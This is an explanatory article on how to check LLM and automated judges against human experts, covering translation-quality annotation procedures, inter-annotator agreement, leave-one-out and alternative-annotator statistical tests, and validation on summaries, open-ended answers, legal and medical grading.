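The in-house group followed WMT's procedure but marked five times as many errors as WMT's annotators, so the choice of annotators and the time they took seem to matter more than the procedure. The last row counts how many groups of translations had significantly different scores. Telling more translations apart doesn't prove that their order is right. The two new groups of annotators disagreed about the order, with the in-house annotators scoring Claude 3.5 above the human translation and the translators scoring it below.

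At the translators' pace, three people rating 100 segments each would need about 32 hours in total, compared with less than three hours at WMT's pace. That is still a manageable amount of work for a one-off check that will decide how a company handles millions of segments.

### What annotators see

A translator who sees one English sentence at a time often can't tell whether "it" should be masculine, feminine or neuter in German, because the noun it refers to may be two sentences back. MQM and ESA annotators therefore score single segments with the rest of the document in view. Freitag and colleagues link premature claims that machines had equalled human translators to poor evaluation practice, such as having inexperienced raters judge isolated sentences. A program that scores segments in isolation can't detect that the spelling of a name changes between paragraphs, so it should get the same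 context as the experts.

Annotators also need the source text. In 2020, WMT's crowd workers for Chinese to English compared each translation with a human translation instead of the Chinese original, and their ranking correlated negatively with the professionals' ranking.

Seeing rival translations together makes annotators more consistent. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professionals rate translations one at a time under MQM, two at a time under MQM, and two at a time with a simple verdict on which was better. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated on which of the two translations each annotator preferred, was as follows:

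| | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The gain for Chinese is small, but annotators marked errors far more consistently when they saw the translations together. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, annotators marked the same words in both 68% of the time if they saw the translations together and 27% if they saw them separately. The verdict-only method costs about a third less than MQM, but annotators don't mark errors, so there are none to compare with those a program marks.

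All these alphas are low for professionals who regularly rate translations. Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality, so the annotators were often choosing between two translations with hardly any difference. Agreement on such a sample is weak evidence of how well the same people would agree on a mixture of good and bad translations.

Zouhar and colleagues found that showing three translations on screen instead of one in ESA reduced the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17. In a smaller trial with one translation on screen, the new instructions and verbal descriptions reduced the gap from 15.9 points with ordinary ESA to 13.4. They found only slight distortions from showing translations side by side. A strong translation lowered the scores of the others on the same screen a little, and position made almost no difference.

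Annotators can also start from somebody else's marks. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, asked professionals to revise existing MQM marks, which came from the same person, from another professional or from a program. Annotators did not know which. For Chinese to English, the revisions amounted to these percentages of the original marks:

| Source of the original marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | New marks added |
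|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same annotator | 11% | 8% | 81% | 30% |
| Another annotator | 25% | 13% | 62% | 59% |
| Program | 29% | 23% | 48% | 174% |

Even annotators who revised their own work found nearly a third more errors, so a single reading misses many. Revision also increased agreement between annotators. For English to German, the pairwise accuracy of one annotator against another rose from 0.57 to as much as 0.66.

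Experts took 2% to 12% less time to revise a program's marks than to start from scratch, and the ratings improved too. However, this method is unsuitable for checking that program, because if experts start with its marks and keep half of them, part of the agreement between program and expert is copying. Two experts' ratings also stop being independent once one has revised the other's, so their agreement can no longer be used as a standard for judging the program. It is sensible for every expert to start from unmarked text and revise only their own marks.

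### Control items

Control items are texts for which the organiser already knows something about the right answer. The simplest is a duplicate, which the same annotator scores twice. Zouhar and colleagues included repeated translations in their main trial and found that an annotator's two scores for the same translation differed by 8 to 14 points on average, depending on the layout. A program whose scores typically differ from an expert's by 10 points would be about as close to that expert as the expert's own second scores.

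Planted errors test whether annotators pay attention. In one document for each of two language pairs, Riley and colleagues marked as major errors one or two words that none of three earlier annotators had marked. Most annotators who revised the existing marks deleted or corrected most of the false ones. On average they left 13% untouched for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German, and one English-to-German annotator left 79%. To test annotators who start without existing marks, one could instead add a real mistake to a good translation.

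It is best to decide in advance what to do if an annotator fails a quality check. Song and colleagues excluded one Chinese-to-English annotator who marked far more errors than the others. Because each document needed the same three annotators, they lost every document this person had worked on, and the sample fell from 377 segments to 220. Having a replacement annotator ready is better than losing this much data. The decision to exclude someone should be based on control items or other experts' ratings, never on how well the annotator agrees with the program under test, because removing people who disagree with the program makes the program look better.

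### Strict and lenient annotators

Two competent annotators can agree on which translations are better and still give very different totals. Freitag and colleagues gave their six MQM annotators for each language pair roughly equal numbers of segments from every system, so the annotators' average scores should have been close. But the averages ranged from 1.69 to 2.45 penalty points per segment for English to German, and from 3.50 to 6.27 for Chinese to English, where the strictest annotator gave 79% more points than the most lenient.

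Multiplying each annotator's totals by a constant would not correct for the differences between annotators, because those differences are not the same for fluency and accuracy. One Chinese-to-English annotator gave almost twice the average number of points for fluency but slightly fewer than average for accuracy. Another gave 43% fewer than average for fluency and 28% fewer for accuracy.

The safest remedy is to have the same annotators rate every system's translation of a document, as Song and colleagues did. A strict annotator then lowers every system's score for that document, so the comparison between systems stays fair. Freitag and colleagues also rotated the documents through all 20 possible groups of three from their six annotators, so that no annotator was confined to one set of colleagues or texts.

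A common statistical remedy is to standardise the scores:

z = (score − annotator's mean) / annotator's standard deviation

If one annotator gives three texts 90, 80 and 70, and another gives three texts 60, 50 and 40, standardising turns both sets of scores into 1, 0 and −1. If both annotators rated the same texts, this fairly corrects for a 30-point difference in strictness. If they rated different texts and the gap arose because the second annotator's texts were worse, standardising erases a real difference in quality. Riley and colleagues cite 2021 work by Knowles showing that standardising can do harm in the wrong setting.

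Standardised scores also have no fixed meaning. A z-score of 0 means that a text is average for that annotator, and an average text may be excellent or unusable. These scores can help to rank systems, but a pass mark has to be set on the original scale. Anyone setting a pass mark should train the annotators together on shared examples before the work starts and average several ratings of each text, instead of standardising the scores.

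### How many ratings, and of which texts

The number of ratings needed depends on the decision they inform. To find how many are needed to rank translation systems, Freitag and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from their full data and checked how well each sample's ranking matched the full one. To reach an average Kendall's τ of 0.9, they needed 951 ratings per system for English to German (22% of the ratings they had) and 3,720 for Chinese to English (62%). Chinese to English probably needed more because its annotators differed more in strictness and its systems differed less from each other.

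They also tested how best to allocate 900 ratings. Rating three consecutive sentences from each of many documents gave a more accurate ranking than rating longer stretches of fewer documents. Machine translation quality varied widely between documents, and the same documents tended to be hard for all the systems, so a sample from a few documents may well be too easy or too hard. For the same reason, it helps to use the same sentences for every system.

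If the aim is only to rank systems, it is better to spend the money on rating many texts once each than on rating a few texts several times. Checking an automated score, however, requires several expert ratings for some texts, so that the score can be compared with a second expert. The procedures below need about 100 such texts, preferably each rated by three experts.

The texts should be a random sample of those the program will score in use. Samples chosen for other purposes, such as the inputs WMT selected in 2025 because systems differed most on them, or Song and colleagues' closely matched pairs, can give misleading results. A random sample may contain very few bad translations, so if the main purpose is to catch them, it makes sense to add more and report their results separately.

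### What a second expert achieves

How closely a program should agree with an expert depends on the texts, and comparing two experts shows how much agreement to expect. A correlation of 0.60 between program and expert is poor if the texts are sentences with obvious mistakes and two experts reach 0.95. If the texts are literary passages and two experts reach 0.45, the program may be as good a judge as anyone available. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) includes human annotators in its ranking of metrics to establish an upper bound on what a metric could achieve.

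Human agreement is not strictly an upper bound, however. Suppose each expert's score is the text's true quality plus a random error of the expert's own, and let r be the correlation between two such experts. Standard formulas then give these correlations:

| Comparison | Formula | If r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | r | 0.50 |
| One expert with the average of k others | r / √(r + (1 − r)/k) | 0.61 (k = 3) |
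| A perfect program with one expert | √r | 0.71 |
| A perfect program with the average of k experts | √(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)) | 0.87 (k = 3) |

A program can agree with an expert better than another expert does, because only one person's errors lower the agreement instead of two people's. The program and the expert must also be compared with the same kind of reference. In the table, a program that reaches 0.60 against the average of three experts is about level with a single expert, who would reach 0.61 against the average of three others. Comparing the program's 0.60 with the 0.50 that experts reach with each other would make the program look better than an expert.

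### Leaving one expert out

The fair way to compare a program with a second expert is called leave-one-out. Each expert is left out in turn, and the program and that expert are compared on how well they agree with the remaining experts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this into a statistical test that gives a yes or no answer on whether the program can replace the experts.

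The test begins with single texts. Suppose three experts score a translation 80, 70 and 90, and the program gives it 78. For numerical scores, the test uses the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared distance from the remaining experts' scores.

| Expert left out | Remaining scores | Expert's error | Program's error | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 (80) | 70, 90 | 10.0 | 10.2 | Expert |
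| Expert 2 (70) | 80, 90 | 15.8 | 8.6 | Program |
| Expert 3 (90) | 80, 70 | 15.8 | 5.8 | Program |

For accept or reject decisions, the test uses the share of remaining experts who made the same decision.

The next step is to count over all the texts. Let ρ_f be the share of texts on which the program is at least as close as the expert who was left out, and ρ_h the share on which that expert is at least as close as the program. A tie counts towards both. The program doesn't have to win outright, because it is much cheaper than an expert. Calderon and colleagues subtract an allowance, ε, from the expert's share and test whether

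ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

To see whether the result could be luck, the test gives each text a value d. It is 1 if only the expert was closer, −1 if only the program was closer, and 0 for a tie. With d̄ for the average of these values, s for their standard deviation and n for the number of texts,

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

A strongly negative t favours the program. Here are invented results for 100 texts, with ε set at 0.2:

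| | Program closer | Expert closer | Tie | ρ_f | ρ_h | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Expert 1 | 45 | 40 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −2.70 | 0.004 |
| Against Expert 2 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −4.57 | under 0.001 |
| Against Expert 3 | 35 | 45 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.65 | −1.12 | 0.13 |

Running three tests raises the chance of a false positive, so the procedure applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. It compares the three p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The program beats Experts 1 and 2 but not Expert 3, so its winning rate is two thirds. It passes because the test requires at least half. To compare several programs, Calderon and colleagues recommend the average of the ρ_f values, here 0.62, because it reflects both how often a program does well and how many experts it beats.

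If ε were 0.1, the p-value against Expert 1 would be 0.054, the winning rate would drop to one third, and the program would fail. The choice of ε can therefore change the result. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every LLM failed when ε was below 0.05 and nearly every one passed when it was above 0.3. They suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for crowd workers, reasoning that experts cost more to hire and give more reliable ratings. These values make sense for research, but 0.2 is generous if a missed error could harm a patient. The choice should reflect the harm mistakes could do as well as the cost of experts, and the checker should set ε before seeing the results.

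Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three experts and 50 to 100 texts. With an ε of 0.1, programs that passed usually needed 100 to 150 texts. A checker with only one trusted expert can use a variant of the test that compares how close the program and less qualified annotators come to the expert's judgements. A company that plans to use a program in five domains should test it separately in each and apply the correction to all the comparisons together.

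Ties are a weakness of this test. If experts give nearly every text the top mark, a program that always gives the top mark will tie with them nearly every time and may pass, even though it can't detect a bad text. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare ratings more weight in such cases. A chance-corrected measure is also worth reporting alongside the test.

### When the experts rated different texts

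The alternative annotator test needs each expert to rate all the texts, or at least a sizeable sample of them, but translation companies usually spread the work over many people. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with a test that needs at least three human ratings of each text but no record of who gave them.

The procedure bootstraps the texts several hundred times. Each time, it picks three human ratings for every text and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one rating per text with the program's and calculates alpha again. The program passes if alpha falls by less than a margin in at least 95% of the repetitions. With three ratings per text, the margin is

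ε = 0.1 × (1 − α_human)

If the experts' alpha is 0.40, the margin is 0.06, so alpha must stay above 0.34. If their alpha is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01.

In simulations where the right answers were known, the test with 200 texts passed 98% of the programs that were better than the simulated humans and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. With 100 texts, it passed 88% of the better programs. At the same error rate, it passed more of the better programs than the original test did.

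Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets, none of them about translation quality. They ran each LLM on the datasets it could handle, which made 201 combinations. The LLMs passed in 35% of these with a standard prompt that asks the model to reason first, and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. Recent models did not pass on every dataset either. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

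### Experts and LLMs on 70 language pairs

The broadest comparison of LLMs with a second expert in translation is *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, which Almaghout, Federmann and Gao of Apple published in October 2026. They used three sets of ratings:

| Data | Language pairs | Procedure | Independent ratings per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's own web texts | 70 | MQM | 2 |
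| WMT 2023 | 2 | MQM | 3 |
| WMT 2025, without speech | 14 | ESA | 2 or more |

Apple's passages were typically around 140 words, and each language pair had 50 to 200 of them. An outside company hired the annotators. The LLMs were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, and each received much the same instructions as the human annotators. To compare scores, Almaghout and colleagues replaced one round of human ratings at a time with the LLM's, calculated alpha for the new group and averaged the results. In the WMT 2023 data, this leaves two humans in each group of three, so the LLM's alpha includes some agreement between humans, and the actual gaps between LLMs and experts are probably larger than the reported ones.

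Agreement was low both between two experts and between an expert and an LLM. Nearly all language pairs and domains fell below 0.667, which Krippendorff suggests as the lowest alpha that supports even tentative conclusions. Experts reached that threshold for MQM scores on Russian to English and Chinese to English. A later section explains the unusual reason for their very high agreement on Egyptian Arabic in the WMT 2025 data. The threshold may be too strict for long passages, where two good translators can notice different small flaws. Almaghout and colleagues say that nobody has yet established a realistic threshold.

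For the WMT 2023 scores, experts agreed with each other significantly better than LLMs agreed with them. The one exception was Gemini on Chinese to English, which was level. The F1 values for marked errors show where the LLMs fell behind:

| WMT 2023, F1 | Two experts | LLM and expert |
|---|---|---|
| Marks that overlap at all | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
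| Punctuation errors | 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Passages with no errors | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.15 |

Three of the four LLMs came close to the experts on major errors, but all four did much worse on minor ones. The gap on minor errors matters more as translation improves, because the best systems make few major errors and differ mainly in minor ones. LLMs like these may catch mistakes that change a text's meaning but be of little use for choosing between two good systems.

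The bottom row shows that experts almost never agreed on which of these long passages were free of errors. Anyone who tests a program's accept or reject decisions against one expert's "error-free" labels would be using labels that another expert would mostly contradict. In the WMT 2025 data, experts reached 0.47 on this question and the LLMs reached 0.05 to 0.37.

Almaghout and colleagues compared how well LLMs agreed with experts on ESA scores with how well the experts agreed with each other. In each cell below, the first number is how many language pairs had significantly better agreement between the LLM and the experts, and the second is how many had significantly better agreement among the experts. The remaining pairs showed no statistically significant difference.

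| WMT 2025 domain | Pairs | Gemini | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 14 | 1 / 6 | 0 / 11 | 1 / 11 | 1 / 7 |
| Social media | 14 | 2 / 7 | 2 / 10 | 0 / 8 | 1 / 9 |
| Literary | 12 | 4 / 6 | 1 / 9 | 1 / 7 | 3 / 6 |
| Dialogue | 2 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Education | 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| All | 44 | 8 / 20 | 3 / 32 | 3 / 28 | 6 / 23 |

The experts had higher agreement in 103 of the 176 comparisons, and the LLMs in 20. Gemini came closest to the experts in the literary domain, but even there its agreement was lower than theirs more often than it was higher. Dialogue and education had only two language pairs each, too few to draw conclusions about either domain.

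On Apple's own texts, with MQM scores, the picture changes:

| LLM | From English (19 pairs) | Into English (19 pairs) | Between other languages (32 pairs) | All 70 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 4 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 20 / 2 | 25 / 7 |
| GPT-OSS | 4 / 4 | 2 / 3 | 19 / 4 | 25 / 11 |
| DeepSeek | 0 / 16 | 0 / 18 | 3 / 21 | 3 / 55 |
| Qwen | 1 / 4 | 0 / 8 | 9 / 6 | 10 / 18 |

Gemini and GPT-OSS won far more often than they lost, but 39 of their 50 wins were on language pairs without English. The human annotators agreed with each other notably less on those pairs than on the other two groups. Their disagreement therefore explains part of the LLMs' success.

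Almaghout and colleagues found no significant difference between Gemini and the experts in 38 of the 70 pairs. This doesn't show that Gemini did as well as the experts in those pairs, because they tested for a difference in agreement, and such a test can miss a real difference when the sample is small or the ratings are noisy. In the alternative annotator test, the program passes only if there is enough evidence in its favor, so a noisy sample makes the test harder to pass. The newer version of that test could not be used on most of Apple's data because it needs three human ratings per text and Apple collected two.

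Stronger models than these four are now available. Omar and colleagues tested Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, but not on translation. The results quoted earlier for Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in WMT's 2026 contest measure agreement with annotators but don't include a second annotator's figure for comparison. Newer LLMs may have closed much of the gap, perhaps including on minor errors. A better LLM will not raise the experts' low agreement with each other.

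### Beating a weak baseline

Suppose a careful expert and a careless one rate the same texts, and the careless one's ratings are close to random, so the alpha between them is 0. An LLM gets an alpha of 0.40 with the careful expert and 0 with the careless one, for an average of 0.20. In the leave-one-out comparison, the LLM's 0.20 beats the human baseline of 0. But a second careful expert might have reached 0.60 with the first, and the LLM would then have scored clearly below the human baseline.

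Such a result supports replacing the careless annotator, but it does not show that the LLM can replace an expert. Almaghout and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion from their own results. Calderon and colleagues note that someone could deliberately recruit weak annotators for a program to beat. They want researchers to describe the annotators, publish the ratings and always report human agreement. If that agreement is low, they recommend using more texts and an ε of 0.1 or less.

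Omar and colleagues instead advise against running the test unless the experts' alpha is at least 0.2, because their margin grows as human agreement falls. In their simulations, a program that answered at random sometimes passed when the experts' alpha was below 0.1, but never when it was above 0.1. Song and colleagues' professionals, at 0.22 and 0.23 under ordinary MQM, would barely meet the 0.2 minimum.

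If good annotators are not available for a language pair, an LLM that agrees with the better of two poor annotators may be the best judge available. These ratings cannot show whether it is, because nobody knows which of the two annotators was right. A small set of texts that a trusted translator has carefully reviewed would be more useful than several thousand additional ratings from the same annotators.

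When two rounds of human ratings disagree, a program can still help find out why. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, Almaghout and colleagues found that the two rounds had an alpha that was negative or close to zero. For both language pairs, Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. If the texts had merely been hard to judge, Gemini would probably have agreed about equally badly with both rounds, so a problem with one of the rounds is more likely. Only three people annotated the Thai texts, so a single careless or badly instructed person could have spoiled a large part of a round.

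The program's agreement with one round of ratings is only a reason to look more closely. An annotator may agree with an LLM because both are right, because both miss the same subtle errors, or because the annotator secretly used an LLM to produce the ratings. A third expert should rate some of the passages on which the two rounds differ most, without seeing the program's ratings or those from either round. If the organiser discards the round that disagrees with the program, the remaining ratings will make the program look good even if it isn't.

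## Checking LLM judges on summaries, answers and professional documents

An expert can compare a translation with its source line by line, but few other kinds of machine-written text allow this. A good summary leaves out most of its source, an answer to a question may have no source, and a legal opinion has to suit the client's case. Two excellent answers may also have hardly a sentence in common, so counting the words an answer shares with a human-written one is a poor test of its quality. For such texts, developers rely mostly on LLM judges and check the judges' assessments against those of doctors, lawyers, editors and other experts.

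Quality also has more dimensions. SummEval, a widely used collection of news summaries with human ratings, has separate scores for coherence (the sentences connect logically), consistency (nothing contradicts the article), fluency (each sentence is well formed) and relevance (the summary keeps the important content). A fluent summary can still get a date wrong. A judge may score one dimension accurately and another inaccurately, so each dimension needs its own check.

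### Summaries

SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5, so it is possible to compare one judge with two groups of people on the same texts. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, did this with Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters. These are Pearson correlations:

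| | Judge with experts | Judge with crowd | Experts with crowd | One crowd worker with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

Anyone with only the crowd ratings would conclude that the judge was useless. The usual check, whether raters agree with each other, would not have revealed the problem, because the crowd workers agreed quite well. Using a larger judge would not have helped either. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.55 for the largest, but the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

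Narayanan found the problem by calculating how much of the variation in the ratings depended on which system wrote the summary. It was 18% to 34% for the experts, depending on the dimension, but about 1% for the crowd, no more than chance would produce. The crowd's ratings varied with the article instead, so these workers may have been rating the news story more than the summary. This check takes a few minutes and is worth doing before using any set of ratings to compare systems.

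The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores during the second. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. One expert's average correlation with the other two, 0.76, is therefore probably too high a standard for the LLM judge's correlation of 0.55.

An older and much larger comparison seems to point the other way. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 LLMs on 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items. When items were rated on a scale, all the models agreed better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features, which LLMs also pick up easily, while experts apply stricter criteria. But the expert and non-expert ratings came largely from different datasets. Non-experts judged, for example, whether a reply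 fits a telephone conversation, while experts rated translations and chains of reasoning, so the difference may be due to the texts as much as to the raters. Narayanan's comparison avoids this problem, but it covers a single dataset with unusually uninformative crowd ratings.

The results of Bavaresco and colleagues also varied enormously from one task to another. For some of the datasets they estimated a human yardstick, the average agreement between a single rater and the combined ratings of everyone, including that rater. Including the rater's own score makes this a harder standard than leave-one-out. GPT-4o, the best model overall, did as follows:

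| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | Human yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written recipes | ρ | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of one-sentence summaries | κ | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| News summaries | ρ | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Replies in a chat between strangers | ρ | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Soundness of logical reasoning | κ | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Asking the models to reason first, adding examples or rewording the prompt brought no consistent improvement. On a set of medical questions, GPT-4o's κ was 0.01. It gave a usable rating in only about a third of cases, and the researchers replaced the missing ratings with random ones, which contributed to the low score. But Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B gave usable ratings in more than 95% of cases and did no better, so refusals alone don't explain such results. Reporting the share of usable ratings alongside κ helps readers distinguish refusals from poor judgement.

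All 11 models are now obsolete. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested two newer open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, on SummEval in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. The models' alphas with the experts were between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but −0.42 and −0.11 for fluency.

A negative alpha can come from a difference in scale, even if the judge doesn't prefer bad writing. If the experts gave every summary a 5 and the judge gave every summary a 3, alpha would be about −1, although the judge put no pair in the wrong order. A similar shift probably happened here. The prompt told the judges that a fluent summary has no formatting problems, and all the summaries in SummEval are in lower case, so the judges may have marked nearly everything down. Narayanan's judge had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts on fluency, and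 such a shift doesn't affect correlation.

Haldar and colleagues then fitted simple classifiers that predict the experts' rating from the judge's internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. On fluency, these classifiers reached alphas of 0.56 to 0.60. Haldar and colleagues conclude that a judge's activations can be a better guide to quality than its score. But part of the gain may come from training the classifiers on 1,280 expert ratings, from which they could learn how the experts use the scale. Someone with that many ratings should first try rescaling the judge's own scores, because it is far simpler.

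Every new result on SummEval also calls for caution because Bavaresco and colleagues list it among the datasets that have leaked, meaning that LLMs may have seen the ratings during training.

An LLM judge can also split a summary into single facts and label each one, for example as supported by the source or not. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) checked such a judge on meeting summaries by having two people label 741 of its facts. The judge agreed with them on completeness about as well as they agreed with each other, but it did worse on conciseness and faithfulness.

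The judge had labelled about 79% of the facts as supported, so a person who approved everything would have agreed with it on about 79% of a random sample. The researchers therefore drew equal numbers of facts with each label. This makes the test fairer, but the result no longer estimates agreement in ordinary use. Suppose people confirm 90% of the judge's "supported" labels and 60% of its "unsupported" ones. Agreement is 75% in the equal sample, but in ordinary use, where 79% of labels are "supported", it is 0.79 × 90% + 0.21 × 60%, or about 84%. The people also worked from the judge's own list of facts, so this check can't reveal facts the judge left out.

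### Open-ended answers

One task in the 2025 WMT contests covered text other than translations. For *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had people rate 16 LLMs' answers to 46 open-ended questions in ten languages, such as a request for a news article about a new shopping centre. The raters scored instruction following, naturalness and coherence from 1 to 7. They also rated summaries of product and restaurant reviews written in several languages. LLM judges then received the same instructions as the raters.

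| Judge | Answers: ranking systems | Answers: one at a time | Summaries: ranking systems | Summaries: one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Command A | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

All the figures are pairwise accuracies. Those for single texts count a tie as a third answer, as WMT's translation measure did in 2025, so they are not directly comparable with the figures for systems. Still, as in translation, the large judges rank whole systems almost as people do but are much less reliable at picking the better of two answers to the same question. The system rankings agree partly because the systems differed a lot, with average scores from people ranging from 4.27 to 6.13.

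On every criterion for summaries, GPT-4.1 gave perfect scores to almost everything written by between four and nine of the systems. These scores can place those systems above the bad ones but can't distinguish them from each other. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the good system rankings for summaries partly reflect irrelevant properties of the text. The human ratings may also contain errors, because the raters read the foreign-language reviews in machine translation, and a mistranslated review could have made a faithful summary look wrong.

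Newer models have since replaced GPT-4.1 and the other judges in the table.

### Work for professionals

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models produce the kinds of documents that professionals make at work, such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations to write the tasks. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the documents without being told who had made them. Each comparison took over an hour, so OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, for the 220 tasks it made public.

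The agreement measure gives each verdict a number: 1 if the model's document is better, 0 if the professional's is, and 0.5 for a tie. With H for the expert's verdict and A for the grader's,

agreement = average of (1 − |H − A|)

The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The gap is larger than it looks because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. It would get half credit whenever the expert had a preference and full credit whenever the expert saw a tie. The grader scored 15.7 points above 50%, about three quarters of the experts' 20.8.

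More recent judges have done better when checked against professionals, at least on small samples. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on reports of AI-run research projects. Five experts judged each of ten pairs of reports, with the order randomised and the systems' names hidden. The judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge's 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%, which includes 58%, so this doesn't prove that it agrees with an expert more often than a second expert would. Even a judge with higher agreement than a second expert would not necessarily have better taste than the experts, as the formulas for a second expert showed.

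Deciding which text is better is also the easiest part of judging. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared LLM judges' ratings of responses to occupational tasks with workers' ratings. Judges that ranked the responses in the same order as the workers could still give higher or lower scores overall and accept a different number of responses. In one case, a change to the judging procedure improved agreement on the ranking but worsened agreement on average scores.

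*Law.* *BenGER* (2026) had LLMs and human reviewers grade solutions to German legal problems. The reviewers disagreed considerably, with their highest and lowest marks for the same solution 23.9 points apart on average. The LLM judge's average mark was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average, which shows only that it was about as strict as they were overall. In the alternative annotator test against an expert, GPT-5.4-mini passed on solutions written by people but failed on solutions written by LLMs. Its correlation with the expert on the correctness of the result was 0.76 for the human solutions and 0.62 for the LLM solutions.

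Bavaresco and colleagues found the same pattern with older models, all of which agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text. LLMs may favour text like their own, or machine answers may be more alike and so harder to rank. Either way, a company that validates a judge on its employees' old reports will probably overestimate how well the judge rates a chatbot's reports.

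Agreement with a majority can also hide a legitimate disagreement. Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave 15 answers from the Thai bar examination to three trained examiners and 26 LLMs, all with the same grading regulation and model answer. The regulation settles how to mark ten of the answers, and all 29 raters gave those ten similar marks. On the other five, one examiner read the regulation differently from the other two. Twenty-two of the LLMs marked in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority reading. A bar council that chose an LLM judge for its agreement with the examiners as a group would lose the minority reading. On such questions, someone has to decide which reading is right before the judge can be checked.

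### Yes-or-no criteria

Many developers now replace the overall score with a list of criteria that a text either meets or doesn't. OpenAI's HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, is the best-studied example. A criterion might be that the answer tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on 34 such criteria.

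Two physicians agreed on about 78% of these decisions. But they marked 77% of the criteria as met, so two people marking criteria at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²), and Cohen's κ is a little under 0.4. HealthBench uses macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A grader that marked every criterion as met would get 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", for a macro F1 of about 0.44.

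The original grader, GPT-4.1, reached 0.709. OpenAI has since replaced that model, and two newer checks on the same physicians' labels came to opposite conclusions. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, an open model, on all of the labels. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, tested its graders on a small part of them.

| Labels | Grader with physicians | Physicians with each other |
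|---|---|---|
| All 29,511 cases (*MeditronFO*) | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| 52 conversations (*JHealthBench-L*) | 0.667 to 0.674 | 0.728 |

The graders' figures are close together, but the physicians' agreement changed, and this alone decides whether the grader beats a second physician. With 52 conversations, the difference could easily be luck, which is a good reason not to rely on a human baseline from a small sample or borrow one from another study.

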